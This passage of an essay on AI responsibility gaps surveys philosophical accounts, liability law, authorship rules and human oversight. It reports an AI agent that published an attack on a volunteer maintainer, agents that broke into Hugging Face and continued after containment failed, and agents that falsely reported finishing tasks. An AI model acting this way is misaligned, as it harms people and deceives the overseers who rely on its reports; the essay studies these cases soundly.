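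In the remaining cases, everyone behaved well. Suppose the clinic had good reasons to use the system, warned its patients and offered second tests, but one patient was still harmed by a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody deserves blame for that. But Matthias himself describes a technician who steers a Mars rover by remote control, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, and he does not regard this as a threat to morality. He therefore needs a reason to treat the loss of a rover that learns differently from this one. Peter Königs (2022) challenges defenders of responsibility gaps to explain exactly when such gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them.

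John Danaher worries that people who suffer a serious harm will look for someone to punish and, if nobody deserves it, may punish the wrong person or lose confidence in the law. This is a prediction about how people react, so it could be true even if the clinic's case is morally no different from bad luck.

Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a responsibility gap. He sees holding people responsible as a flexible set of practices, which includes asking for reasons and correcting conduct as well as blaming. Such practices have adapted to new technologies before. His reply is convincing about the demand for reasons, which a clinic can meet even when it did nothing wrong, but less convincing about blame, because it is unfair to blame people who did nothing wrong.

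Maximilian Kiener goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. Several people can each be responsible for the same harm, and with AI there are usually many who knew enough and could have done something. The difficulty is deciding how to deal with all of them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter that also denies the gap, distinguishes not knowing who is responsible from there being nobody responsible. If you step in chewing gum, for example, somebody is to blame, but you will never find out who.

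The chapter's larger example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship had design flaws. Many people were responsible, and investigators had to establish how far each of them was. This fits Kiener's description of an abundance of responsibility, but the case ended without a conviction. In 1990 a judge stopped the manslaughter trial of the ferry company because English law then required prosecutors to prove the guilt of an individual senior enough to embody the company, and they could not. Parliament changed the law in 2007 so that a jury can convict a company for the way its senior managers organised its activities.

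### Blame, compensation and answers

Much of the disagreement over responsibility gaps can be resolved by specifying what is missing. Blame is missing only when everyone took reasonable care over a risk worth taking. Such cases are real but narrower than Matthias claims, and they existed before AI. They may become more common if more harm involves systems whose faults nobody could reasonably have found. Treating each one as a moral emergency would be a mistake, because pressure to find a culprit can create a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it.

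Gaps in compensation result from liability rules, not from the nature of learning machines. Under strict liability or with an insurance fund, an injured patient can be compensated without settling who is morally responsible.

*Answerability* does not require fault either, so the clinic can still answer for its use of the system. But like the lender, it may be unable to explain why the system went wrong in a particular case, and neither an honest manager nor a payment supplies that explanation. A further question is whether someone can take on the duty to answer by agreeing to it.

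### Four older barriers

Matthias contrasts learning machines with conventional programs. He says that errors in conventional programs are always the programmer's and can always be found and fixed. The Ariane 5 failure suggests that this view is too optimistic. In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum had described four barriers to accountability for ordinary software.

Nissenbaum's first barrier is the problem of *many hands*, which also arose over the refused loan. The second is the attitude to *bugs*. If everyone accepts that all software has faults, a harmful fault seems unavoidable, and nobody asks whether someone should have caught it. The third is *scapegoating*, in which people blame the computer, as when a clerk tells a customer that the system will not allow a request. The fourth is *ownership without liability*, in which companies claim the rights to their software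 and the profits from it, while their licences disclaim responsibility for what it does.

These barriers make it hard to hold responsible people to account, but they don't mean that nobody is responsible. Each has a remedy: records of who did what, a standard of care for testing, or a limit on what a licence can disclaim. Nissenbaum also warned against confusing accountability with liability to pay compensation.

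### A committee nobody agrees with

Better records would not solve one version of the problem of many hands. Suppose a committee of three decides whether the lender should install its scoring system. Under the rules, the committee should install the system if it is accurate, it is fair to people with medical debts, and staff can overrule it. The committee votes on each question separately.

| | Accurate? | Fair? | Can staff overrule it? | Install it? |
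|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the lender installs a system that all three members think it should not install. This is a *discursive dilemma*, in which majority votes on the reasons support one decision and a majority vote on the decision supports the opposite.

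The system then refuses the woman with the medical bankruptcy. Ana, Ben and Chloe can each say that they thought the lender should not install it. Yet any of them could have prevented the installation. Ana, for example, could have voted that the system was inaccurate, and that condition would have failed. But she believed it was accurate, so she would have had to misreport her opinion. If we cannot reasonably expect that of her, she had no fair opportunity to prevent the decision, and neither did the others. On that view, no individual is responsible. If the rules had let her object to the decision as a whole, she would have less of an excuse.

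Responsibility can also be *fragmented*, so that no one is responsible for everything a decision rests on. In the example, Ana and Ben are responsible for the finding that the system is accurate, Ana and Chloe for the finding that it is fair, and Ben and Chloe for the finding that staff can overrule it. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have studied such cases with game theory. They define a person as responsible for an outcome if that person helped to cause it and had a reasonable opportunity to avoid doing so. They prove that a procedure can rule out both gaps and fragmentation only if it is a dictatorship, which here means that one member's votes would have to settle all three questions.

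The lender could put one executive in charge, as many organisations do. Responsibility would be clearer, but she would decide without colleagues who might correct her. The lender could also accept the fragmentation and answer as a company, which gives the applicant someone to question. The result holds even without AI, so some gaps come from how people combine their judgments, and replacing the software would not remove them.

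### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove an impossibility specific to groups of people and AI agents. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares and lay down four axioms:

- *Attributability*: only those whose actions affected the outcome have a share.
- *Foreseeability bound*: nobody's share is greater than the probability they could have given the outcome, in view of what they did and knew.
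- *Non-vacuity*: at least one share is more than trivial.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to one.

The theorem is about loops in which people and AI agents influence one another, such as trading agents that react to human traders who are reacting to them. Each agent has a "compound autonomy" between zero and one, which is roughly the part of its behaviour that falls outside human approval and also rests on information the others cannot see. Let Λ be the lowest such value in a loop of *n* participants. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes of the loop, no participant has foresight greater than 1 − Λ. The participants' shares of responsibility can then total at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than one whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold they call the accountability horizon. For three participants it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each participant can bear at most 0.3,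 so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned. This holds even though the axioms allow AI agents to have shares.

The final step is simple arithmetic and does not use non-vacuity. The result follows mostly from the definitions. If a driver overtakes on a blind bend when the chance of hitting someone is one in a hundred, and she kills a cyclist, most people would hold her wholly responsible. The foreseeability bound limits her share to one per cent, and completeness then requires somebody else to bear the other 99. So the axioms conflict over an ordinary road accident without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that acceptable divisions of responsibility always exist below the horizon, but their proof assumes that the participants' foresight adds up to at least one, which is false of the driver and the cyclist.

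The completeness axiom also treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. By definition, this excludes the abundance of responsibility that Kiener describes. For example, if two people together push a third off a bridge, each may be fully responsible for the death.

The model also omits the decision to set up the loop, and this omission matters more for delegation. Because the model takes the loop as given, the executive who decided to connect the trading agents, who is in the position of Himmelreich's commander, counts as having no effect on what happens within it and, by attributability, gets no share.

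Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which they say checks only the model's internal consistency. They also accept that the impossibility would disappear if responsibility were collective and depended only on whether the group caused the outcome. The theorem is best read as a result about one strict way of dividing responsibility between individuals. It still gives a reason to be careful with feedback loops, which make it harder for each participant to foresee the result.

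### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer, and nobody could tell whose agent it was. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, which is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In his first post, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that low-quality contributions from coding agents had been straining the maintainers, so they had begun to require a human who could show that they understood any new code.

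An account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. According to Willison (2026), the account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him for prejudice. An AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun ran the account using OpenClaw, an open-source program for operating AI agents. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

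The operator then came forward anonymously, six days after the attack. Shambaugh quotes the operator's explanation in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the fourth post of a series. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and kept it running.

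The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. It contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God", an instruction not to stand down when it was right, and an invitation to update the file itself. Shambaugh could not establish which lines the operator had written and which the agent had added. An agent that rewrites its own instructions is close to the case Matthias described, except that people can read this file, unlike the weights of a neural network.

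Shambaugh estimated a 75% probability that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% probability that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% probability that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, and the operator's statement and file could be invented. But in all three cases, a human has something to answer for. In the most likely case, the operator gave an agent a combative character and a public blog, told it to respond without asking, and did not read what it published. The operator may not have foreseen this attack on this person, but a public quarrel was a foreseeable result.

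Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible because no available actor has the capacities it requires. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability". They identified 20 conditions for it by analysing 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which they had originally conducted for a broader project. The conditions include diffusion of responsibility across a supply chain, an actor that nobody can sanction, and a nominally responsible person with no authority to intervene. Two conditions came only from the interviews. One was that practitioners often knew nothing about the standards that applied to their work.

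They then turned the conditions into 20 questions and found that 17 applied to the OpenClaw case. The software's licence disclaims all liability, hundreds of people have contributed to it, and there is no central way to switch agents off. The case was also unusual because the agent was the only visible actor, whereas people who worry about blaming machines generally assume that everyone knows who operates them. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where a discussion linked directly to its blog.

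The list is useful for finding weak points before a system goes into use, but the count of 17 does not measure how unaccountable OpenClaw is. Some conditions, such as the lack of legal personhood, hold for every AI system. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the high count may partly reflect their choice of an exceptionally autonomous system. Their three sources were the software's documentation, Shambaugh's first post and a security analysis, so they did not use the operator's statement. They write that the operator remained unidentifiable for over a week. According to Shambaugh, the operator spoke up sooner but stayed anonymous, which is the more serious obstacle to accountability.

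The incident therefore resembles the chewing gum example more than Matthias's lift, because somebody was responsible but the forum could not reach them. A rule requiring agents to carry a traceable link to their operators would have helped a great deal here, but it would not help with a true gap in blame. Nguyen and colleagues partly allow for this difference by placing their conditions on a scale, from those that existing measures can fix to those that no arrangement can, such as a machine's inability to feel remorse. For the latter, they suggest restricting the system's use or making a human liable regardless of fault.

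### Naming who pays

Legislators have begun to do this for AI systems. Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company, typically its manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how it drives as the *authorised self-driving entity*. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way it drives, but must still insure it and take over on a proper warning. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and withholding safety information from them can be a crime. A 2018 Act makes the insurer pay people whom a self-driving car injures, without anyone first having to work out who was in control, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government aims to have the 2024 Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

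The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes much further. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it will apply to products that come onto the market after that date. Until then, the 1985 rules remain in force. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm caused by a defect, even if it was not careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or another company in the supply chain. A court can order the disclosure of evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, which rules out Matthias's excuse for manufacturers.

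Even so, the directive leaves some victims without compensation. They must still prove that the product was defective, and a system that errs as rarely as anyone could expect may not be. Unless a member state decides otherwise, manufacturers can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a woman's loss when she is refused a loan or the harm to a programmer's reputation. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Shambaugh would have to identify the operator and sue for defamation.

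Compensation also leaves its recipients with unanswered questions. Suppose the cancer system's false alarm leads to an unnecessary operation, and the manufacturer's insurer pays the patient. She may still want to know why the clinic relied on the result, whether anyone doubted it and whether the same thing will happen to the next patient. For cars, the 2024 Act separately provides for inspectors who investigate accidents to prevent more of them and do not assign blame. The directive has no equivalent. It gives the patient access to evidence only as far as she needs it for her claim, and if she settles, the clinic may never have to explain itself.

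## Standing behind a system

Someone at the clinic could stand behind the cancer-detection system and so take on the duty to explain a false alarm to the patient, even if the law does not require it. For example, the medical director could announce before the system goes into use that she will answer for whatever it does.

When a clinic director stands behind a system, her word is worth much only if three things are true. First, she must have agreed to answer for the system before anything went wrong. An engineer at the manufacturer might know everything about it but have promised the patient nothing. Second, she must know enough to explain how the clinic used the system, and have the power to restrict or withdraw it. A press officer could announce that the clinic stands behind the system without being able to explain or change anything. Third, a failure must have consequences for her, such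 as losing her post or having to reopen old cases, because otherwise she has less reason to examine the system before she vouches for it.

A person might not become responsible for harm she could not have prevented just by announcing that she takes responsibility for it. Philosophers have defended three accounts of how someone might come to answer for such harm.

### Accepting the blame beforehand

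*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2013) proposes that a president or general could sign a "blank check", publicly accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever military robots do. Champagne and Tonkens were replying to Sparrow, who imagined a weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and they accept his view that neither the programmers nor the machine can fairly be blamed. Under their proposal, the signer would be responsible for a particular killing even if nothing but her agreement connected her to it. They compare this to language, where the word "chair" refers to chairs only because people agree that it does. Scapegoating creates the same kind of link, but it is unfair because the person blamed hasn't consented. In return for signing, she receives the prestige of her office and any praise the robots earn.

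The proposal has a practical advantage, because an officer who hesitates to sign has a good reason not to deploy the robots. If no officer will sign, the robots should not be used. Champagne and Tonkens, who do not endorse such weapons, suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept the terms. They think the answers might be enough to stop the weapons' development. A clinic could likewise ask its director whether she would accept such terms and what she would want to see before signing.

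However, nobody can become blameworthy by volunteering. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (Kiener, 2022) presents a dilemma: if the commander did something wrong, she deserves blame whether or not she signed, and if she did nothing wrong, blaming her is a mistake, just as it would be to hate a man because he declared himself hateful. Kiener argues that this holds on all the major theories of blame, because blame has to respond to a fault whether it is a negative judgment, a feeling of resentment or a change in a relationship. Criminal punishment also has to respond to a fault, because a conviction condemns the offender.

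Criminal law includes strict liability offences, which require no fault, so Champagne and Tonkens could retreat to a purely legal version of their proposal. Kiener replies that these are mostly minor regulatory offences with little stigma, and that the burden normally falls on those who profit most from a dangerous activity. But shooting prisoners is a war crime, and the commander is not the one who benefits most from the robots. Her consent would make the arrangement fairer if it gave her real control, but she would consent only once, on taking the post, without knowing what the robots would do. Letting her refuse responsibility later would be fairer, but the gap would reopen whenever she refused.

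This argument is convincing about blame and prison, but less so about other burdens. If a woman guarantees her brother's mortgage and he defaults, she owes the bank money because she signed. A minister can promise to resign if a project fails, whoever is at fault. People can therefore choose to take on some burdens, and Champagne and Tonkens need to give up only the claim that blame is one of them.

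The comparison with medical consent is also weaker than it looks. A patient who consents to an operation gives up some of her own grounds for complaint, but a commander cannot do this on behalf of the people her robots kill, who have agreed to nothing.

### Promising an answer

Kiener also proposes a voluntary undertaking, but one that doesn't involve accepting blame. He argues that people can make themselves *answerable* through a normative power, which is an ability to change what people owe or may do by communicating the intention to change it. For example, a patient who consents to an operation makes it permissible, and a friend who promises to help creates an obligation. By answerability Kiener means a moral duty to explain, which can bring further duties to apologise, check on the injured person and prevent a recurrence. Unlike Champagne and Tonkens, he thinks that people can take it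 on after the harm as well as before. In this paper he assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, although he argues elsewhere that AI produces an abundance of responsibility.

His first argument extends the philosopher David Owens's theory that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. If you promise to help me move house, I can insist on your help or release you from the promise. Kiener thinks people who have suffered harm have a similar interest. If the clinic explains a false alarm only as a courtesy, it can stop whenever it likes, but if it owes the patient an explanation, she can demand one or let the matter drop, which gives her an active part in what follows. The director also gains a way to help the patient and repair their relationship.

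Kiener's second argument is contractualist, meaning that it relies on moral principles nobody could reasonably reject. Someone could reasonably reject a principle that let people take on blame, or one that let strangers take responsibility. So Kiener lets people take on only answerability, and only if they were involved in developing or using the system. A stranger's offer might insult the patient or distract her from those who ought to come forward. Among those involved, taking responsibility is worth more the closer the person was to the outcome and the more important their contribution.

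Promises create duties, so the objection that nobody can create responsibility at will has little force against this proposal. A better objection is that the undertaking is redundant, because the patient's need for an explanation already obliges the clinic to give one. Kiener answers that her need creates at most a general duty to help, which belongs to nobody in particular. An undertaking gives her a specific person to ask. He adds that a genuine apology requires responsibility, which her need alone cannot create.

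The point about apology is doubtful. Someone who apologises for something normally admits that they were responsible when it happened. If the director makes herself answerable on Tuesday for an operation on Monday, she does not change who was responsible on Monday. She can commit to explaining and following up, but it is less clear that this gives her anything to apologise for.

Making a promise does not give the director knowledge she lacks either. If nobody can find out why the system misread the scan, she cannot owe the patient that explanation. She can promise to investigate, to disclose what she finds and what remains unknown, and to withdraw the system if the answer is not good enough. She needs access to the records and authority over the system to keep even this promise, so her knowledge and power limit what she can sincerely promise.

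There may also be no volunteers. Kiener thinks that taking responsibility can be a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could do it meaningfully, but he admits that this doesn't guarantee anyone will. He therefore borrows Champagne and Tonkens's idea of making it a condition of holding certain posts. He thinks this would be fair, unlike strict liability, because answerability carries no penalty. The condition makes the arrangement more reliable, but the director then chooses only whether to take the job, which determines what she answers for.

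### Already entangled

The people who build AI systems may have no choice about whether to answer for them. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, starts from *vicarious responsibility*, in which one person answers for another's behaviour. In one case, at a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Everyone expects the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger might, they would have misunderstood something about being parents.

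Goetze explains such cases with *moral entanglement*, a relationship in which it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins. The child acted alone, but the parents have shaped what kind of child he is. Similarly, engineers choose an AI system's training data and the function that rewards its behaviour, and decide when training is finished. Their intentions remain mixed up with its behaviour even if it learned the rest by itself. They should therefore do much of what a blameworthy person would have to do, although they are not to blame.

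Professional codes of ethics already assign such duties to engineers, because engineers are well placed to prevent harm. Goetze thinks this doesn't explain why engineers should answer for the harm, and that it may seem unfair to them. The codes are also hard to enforce. A computing association can expel members, but they can keep working, unlike doctors who lose their licences.

Entanglement is a vague idea, and Goetze's way of measuring it causes a further problem. Goetze holds that strong entanglements create obligations while weak ones create only reasons, and that an entanglement's strength depends on how central the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who regards her work as a vocation would then owe an injured patient more than a colleague who did the same work for the salary. Goetze could reply that "identity" means the role a person occupies, regardless of how much they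 care about it. But then roles would explain the duty, and Goetze would need to explain which roles matter. The theory also doesn't identify which of the dozens of entangled engineers the patient should ask.

Each account makes up for a weakness in another. Goetze explains why the system's failures concern its engineers in a way they don't concern a stranger. Kiener explains how one of these people can become the person from whom the patient can demand an answer. Champagne and Tonkens are right that taking on responsibility should carry a burden, provided that the burden is not undeserved blame.

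### When a machine takes responsibility

Taking responsibility requires more than saying "I take responsibility", which any chatbot can do. On Kiener's two measures, closeness to the outcome and importance of the contribution, an AI system may even be better placed than any human to say it. But the speaker must also understand the commitment and be able to keep it, which is why a three-year-old cannot really promise to pay the mortgage.

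A chatbot that will have no memory of the conversation tomorrow and cannot contact the patient has not made a commitment she can hold it to. The agent that attacked the programmer Scott Shambaugh published an apology but left the attack online. We would call a person who did this insincere, but it is unclear whether the agent ever had a commitment to be insincere about.

Engineers could give a system lasting records, contact with patients and control of some money, which would let it do more of what an answerable person does. But it might still be unable to suffer, and Champagne and Tonkens follow Sparrow in thinking that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.

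A system's words can also bind the company that uses it. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal treated the chatbot's statements as part of the airline's website. If a company lets its chatbot promise customers that a mistake will be put right, a court may hold the company to that promise. The chatbot then conveys the company's promise, as a printed letter would.

### Authors and signatures

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some researchers listed it as a co-author, so medical journals had to decide whether a machine could take responsibility. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise it, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for all of it. Under the fourth condition, each author promises in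 advance to make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity, including the parts that colleagues did. Authors can make this promise without knowing everything about the work themselves.

In 2023 the committee added that chatbots should not be authors "because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, also says that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". Because they are not legal entities, it says, they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. Both committees ask authors to disclose their use of AI and hold authors responsible for what the AI wrote.

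The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, have a similar rule for code. Contributors must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under an open-source licence. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents to add this line because only humans can legally certify this. The person submitting the code must review everything the AI generated, check the licences, sign and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

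The certificate also allows a developer to pass on code that someone else has certified, so the signatures form a chain back to the original contributor. An AI tool cannot certify code, so the first human to handle its code cannot rely on anyone else's certification.

The reasons behind these rules differ. The medical editors assert that a chatbot cannot be responsible, but their rule does not explain why. The reasons concerning copyright and certification depend on legal status, which legislators could change. The rules therefore do little to prove that no AI system could ever stand behind its work. They are better evidence that institutions want the signer to be a person they can question and who has something to lose.

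The rules also assume that the person can review what she signs. A programmer who signs a thousand lines of code that she does not understand has put her name on them but has hardly reviewed them.

### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the *moral crumple zone* after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technical system. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. It crashed after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Elish does not deny that the pilots made errors, but she argues that attention to those errors hid the role of automation, which had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned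 control to them in an emergency.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows that a person can be both at fault and a scapegoat. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, was the only person prosecuted for a failure to which many people had contributed.

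The way companies describe their systems can encourage this pattern. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers call a system autonomous when it works without step-by-step direction, whereas philosophers since Kant have used the word for a capacity to govern oneself by moral principles. A company that blames a deleted database on autonomous behaviour draws attention away from whoever gave the system permission to delete it. Medsker and Virmani add that people often keep such systems reliable by correcting their errors unseen. These workers include data annotators and junior operators on short contracts, and the arrangement exposes them to liability.

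Rules that require human oversight, which are meant to keep someone in control, can create crumple zones of their own. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 human oversight policies in a 2022 paper and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people often accept an algorithm's mistakes and override it when it is right. Second, promising human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial systems, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this case before the agency could go ahead.

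Part of this criticism applies to the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, override outputs and stop the systems. It also calls for overseers to be aware that people tend to over-rely on automated output, but awareness does not remove that tendency. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, part of what Medsker and Virmani call a regulatory retreat.

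### Explainers of record

Bank employees who tell customers about automated loan decisions are a particularly clear example of this position. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly used AI systems, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management settings such as scheduling and recruitment. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers compared who made each decision with who had to explain it.

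They found three roles for the AI system:

| Role | Who decided | What the workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, in healthcare | Clinicians, who could reject the AI's suggestions | Warnings about when the AI might be unreliable |
| Arbiter, in finance | The AI, which approved or denied loans | Reasons and alternatives they could give to customers |
| Manager, in scheduling and recruitment | The AI set the default, and workers had to justify departing from it | Ways to question patterns over time, such as who always got the better tasks |

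Lee and colleagues call the finance workers "explainers-of-record". A 21-year-old banker said that customers asked her, rather than the system, why they had been refused, although she had not made the decision. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only apologise. Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. Their experience suggested that the system had missed something important in these cases, but they had little opportunity to add the missing information or change the result.

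The woman with the medical bankruptcy would probably meet an employee like this. His job obliges him to give her an explanation, but he doesn't know the reasons for the system's decision and has no authority to reopen her case. In the management settings, workers kept some discretion but found it hard to use. A recruiting director said that choosing anything other than the AI's recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending".

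The study is small, and it cannot separate the effects of an AI system's role from those of the industry, because all the arbiters were in finance and all the assistants were in healthcare. The researchers interviewed workers but not their customers. Still, the interviews show why a better explanation on the employee's screen may not be enough. Lee and colleagues recommend explanations that employees can pass on, including what a customer could change to get a different result. They also recommend a way for employees to add context or correct a case, which would give them some power over the decisions they have to explain.

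### Answering for the agenda

The problem gets harder when an AI agent takes hundreds of small steps that nobody has time to approve. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the person who deploys an agent (the "principal") should answer for the agenda she gives it rather than for each step.

One example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour, sorting messages, drafting replies and declining meetings. Checking every item would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might discover harm too late. She therefore writes an agenda in advance that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it must consider and when it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda.

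Suppose she discovers that the agent has repeatedly declined a student's requests for meetings, leaving him without supervision, though each refusal looked reasonable on its own. On Baum and colleagues' account, the student can demand an answer from her, even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his requests. She might justify the pattern by showing that more urgent commitments took priority. Or she might concede that the agenda was inadequate but offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known about the gap. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

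She has to answer even if her agenda was reasonable and her inspections were careful. Shoemaker would object that nobody is answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an opportunity, because she could take precautions against harms of that type. The strength of this reply depends on how broadly one describes the type. She could guard against leaks of confidential drafts in general, but not against a leak through a flaw that nobody knew about. The broad description makes her answerable for almost any leak. That would be unfair if it meant blame or punishment, but it is tolerable if she owes only an honest account.

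In this proposal, the principal's duty comes from her role and requires no declaration. Kiener, a co-author, had relied on such a declaration in 2022. The change removes the need to find volunteers, since someone who deploys an agent cannot avoid answering for it by staying silent.

The agent's provider also has to answer if its software fails to follow a sound agenda. The principal and the provider can each owe the injured person a full account. This protects the principal from taking the blame for the provider's failures, but only if someone can tell whether the agenda or the software failed. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They conclude that principals should postpone using a high-risk system if they cannot properly inspect it. They also acknowledge that written agendas and inspection records could end up satisfying regulators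 without controlling anything.

The proposal covers one human principal. It leaves out organisations, several principals sharing an agent, and agents that act together, so it does not yet apply to the lender, the clinic or the airline. Santoro's suggestions for city governments indicate what a version for institutions might contain. Officials would decide in advance what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it must hand a decision to a person, and what drop in performance triggers a review or shutdown. They could then answer for the trade-offs they authorised, and the employee at the end of the process would not have to defend them alone.

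The anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had an agenda of a kind in the file that set the agent's personality, but that agenda included no effective point at which the agent had to stop and ask. On Baum and colleagues' account, the operator has to answer for the attack even if the agent wrote it without direction. But by staying anonymous, the operator avoided almost all consequences, and Shambaugh could not insist on further answers or check the ones he received.

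## Whether an AI system can be held to account

While the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh stayed hidden, he could address only the agent. It had a name, online accounts and a blog, and it answered people and even apologised. If the agent could have owed him an account of its actions, the operator's silence would have mattered less. Whether an AI system can be the actor in this sense depends on what the role requires.

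### What an actor needs

The requirements that philosophers, lawyers and engineers propose mostly fall under five headings: a grasp of reasons, control, persistence over time, something to lose, and standing to be addressed by others.

A forum asks for a justification, so the actor must be able to judge whether its conduct was right and act on that judgment. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls this capacity moral agency and makes it a condition of being fit to be held responsible. List borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for agents that others can challenge with reasons. A credit-scoring model, like a dog, can be trained but not argued with, because no argument about medical bankruptcies changes its weights. Today's chatbots are much more conversable, since they can state the case against treating illness like overspending and often change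 their answers when someone objects. But a system that discusses reasons well may not act on them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed a great deal of reasoning to plan the intrusion, and DeBardeleben observes that they simply kept pursuing their assigned objective after the containment failed. The reasons a system states also may not be the real causes of what it did.

List's other two conditions are control over the choice and access to the information needed to judge it. A lending system that never receives a letter from the applicant's doctor lacks some of that information. An AI agent that writes its own plan and picks its own tools has control in an everyday sense, but its makers decided how it would tend to use that control. List replies to this kind of worry that parents also shape their children, yet an adult's actions are his own. The comparison overstates the independence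 of present systems, because makers can quickly change a system's character or repeat its training until it behaves as they want, which parents cannot do with their children.

The actor must also still exist when the forum asks its questions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) restricts its proposals to agents that run for long periods and remember past dealings. According to DeBardeleben, a single call to a language model often leaves no memory, and any continuity usually comes from the software around the model. This makes it hard to say what the actor is. The agent that attacked Shambaugh ran on models from several companies, so it consisted of its instructions, memories and accounts rather than any one model. Anyone with access could have copied its files to a second machine, and both copies would then have had the same claim to be the agent that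 wrote the attack.

It matters whether an actor has something to lose, because otherwise the forum's judgment changes nothing for it. Writers disagree about what the loss must be. Some say suffering, DeBardeleben says a career or professional standing, and Leibo and colleagues say it can be money or permission to operate. Current AI systems legally own nothing, although software can control a bank account.

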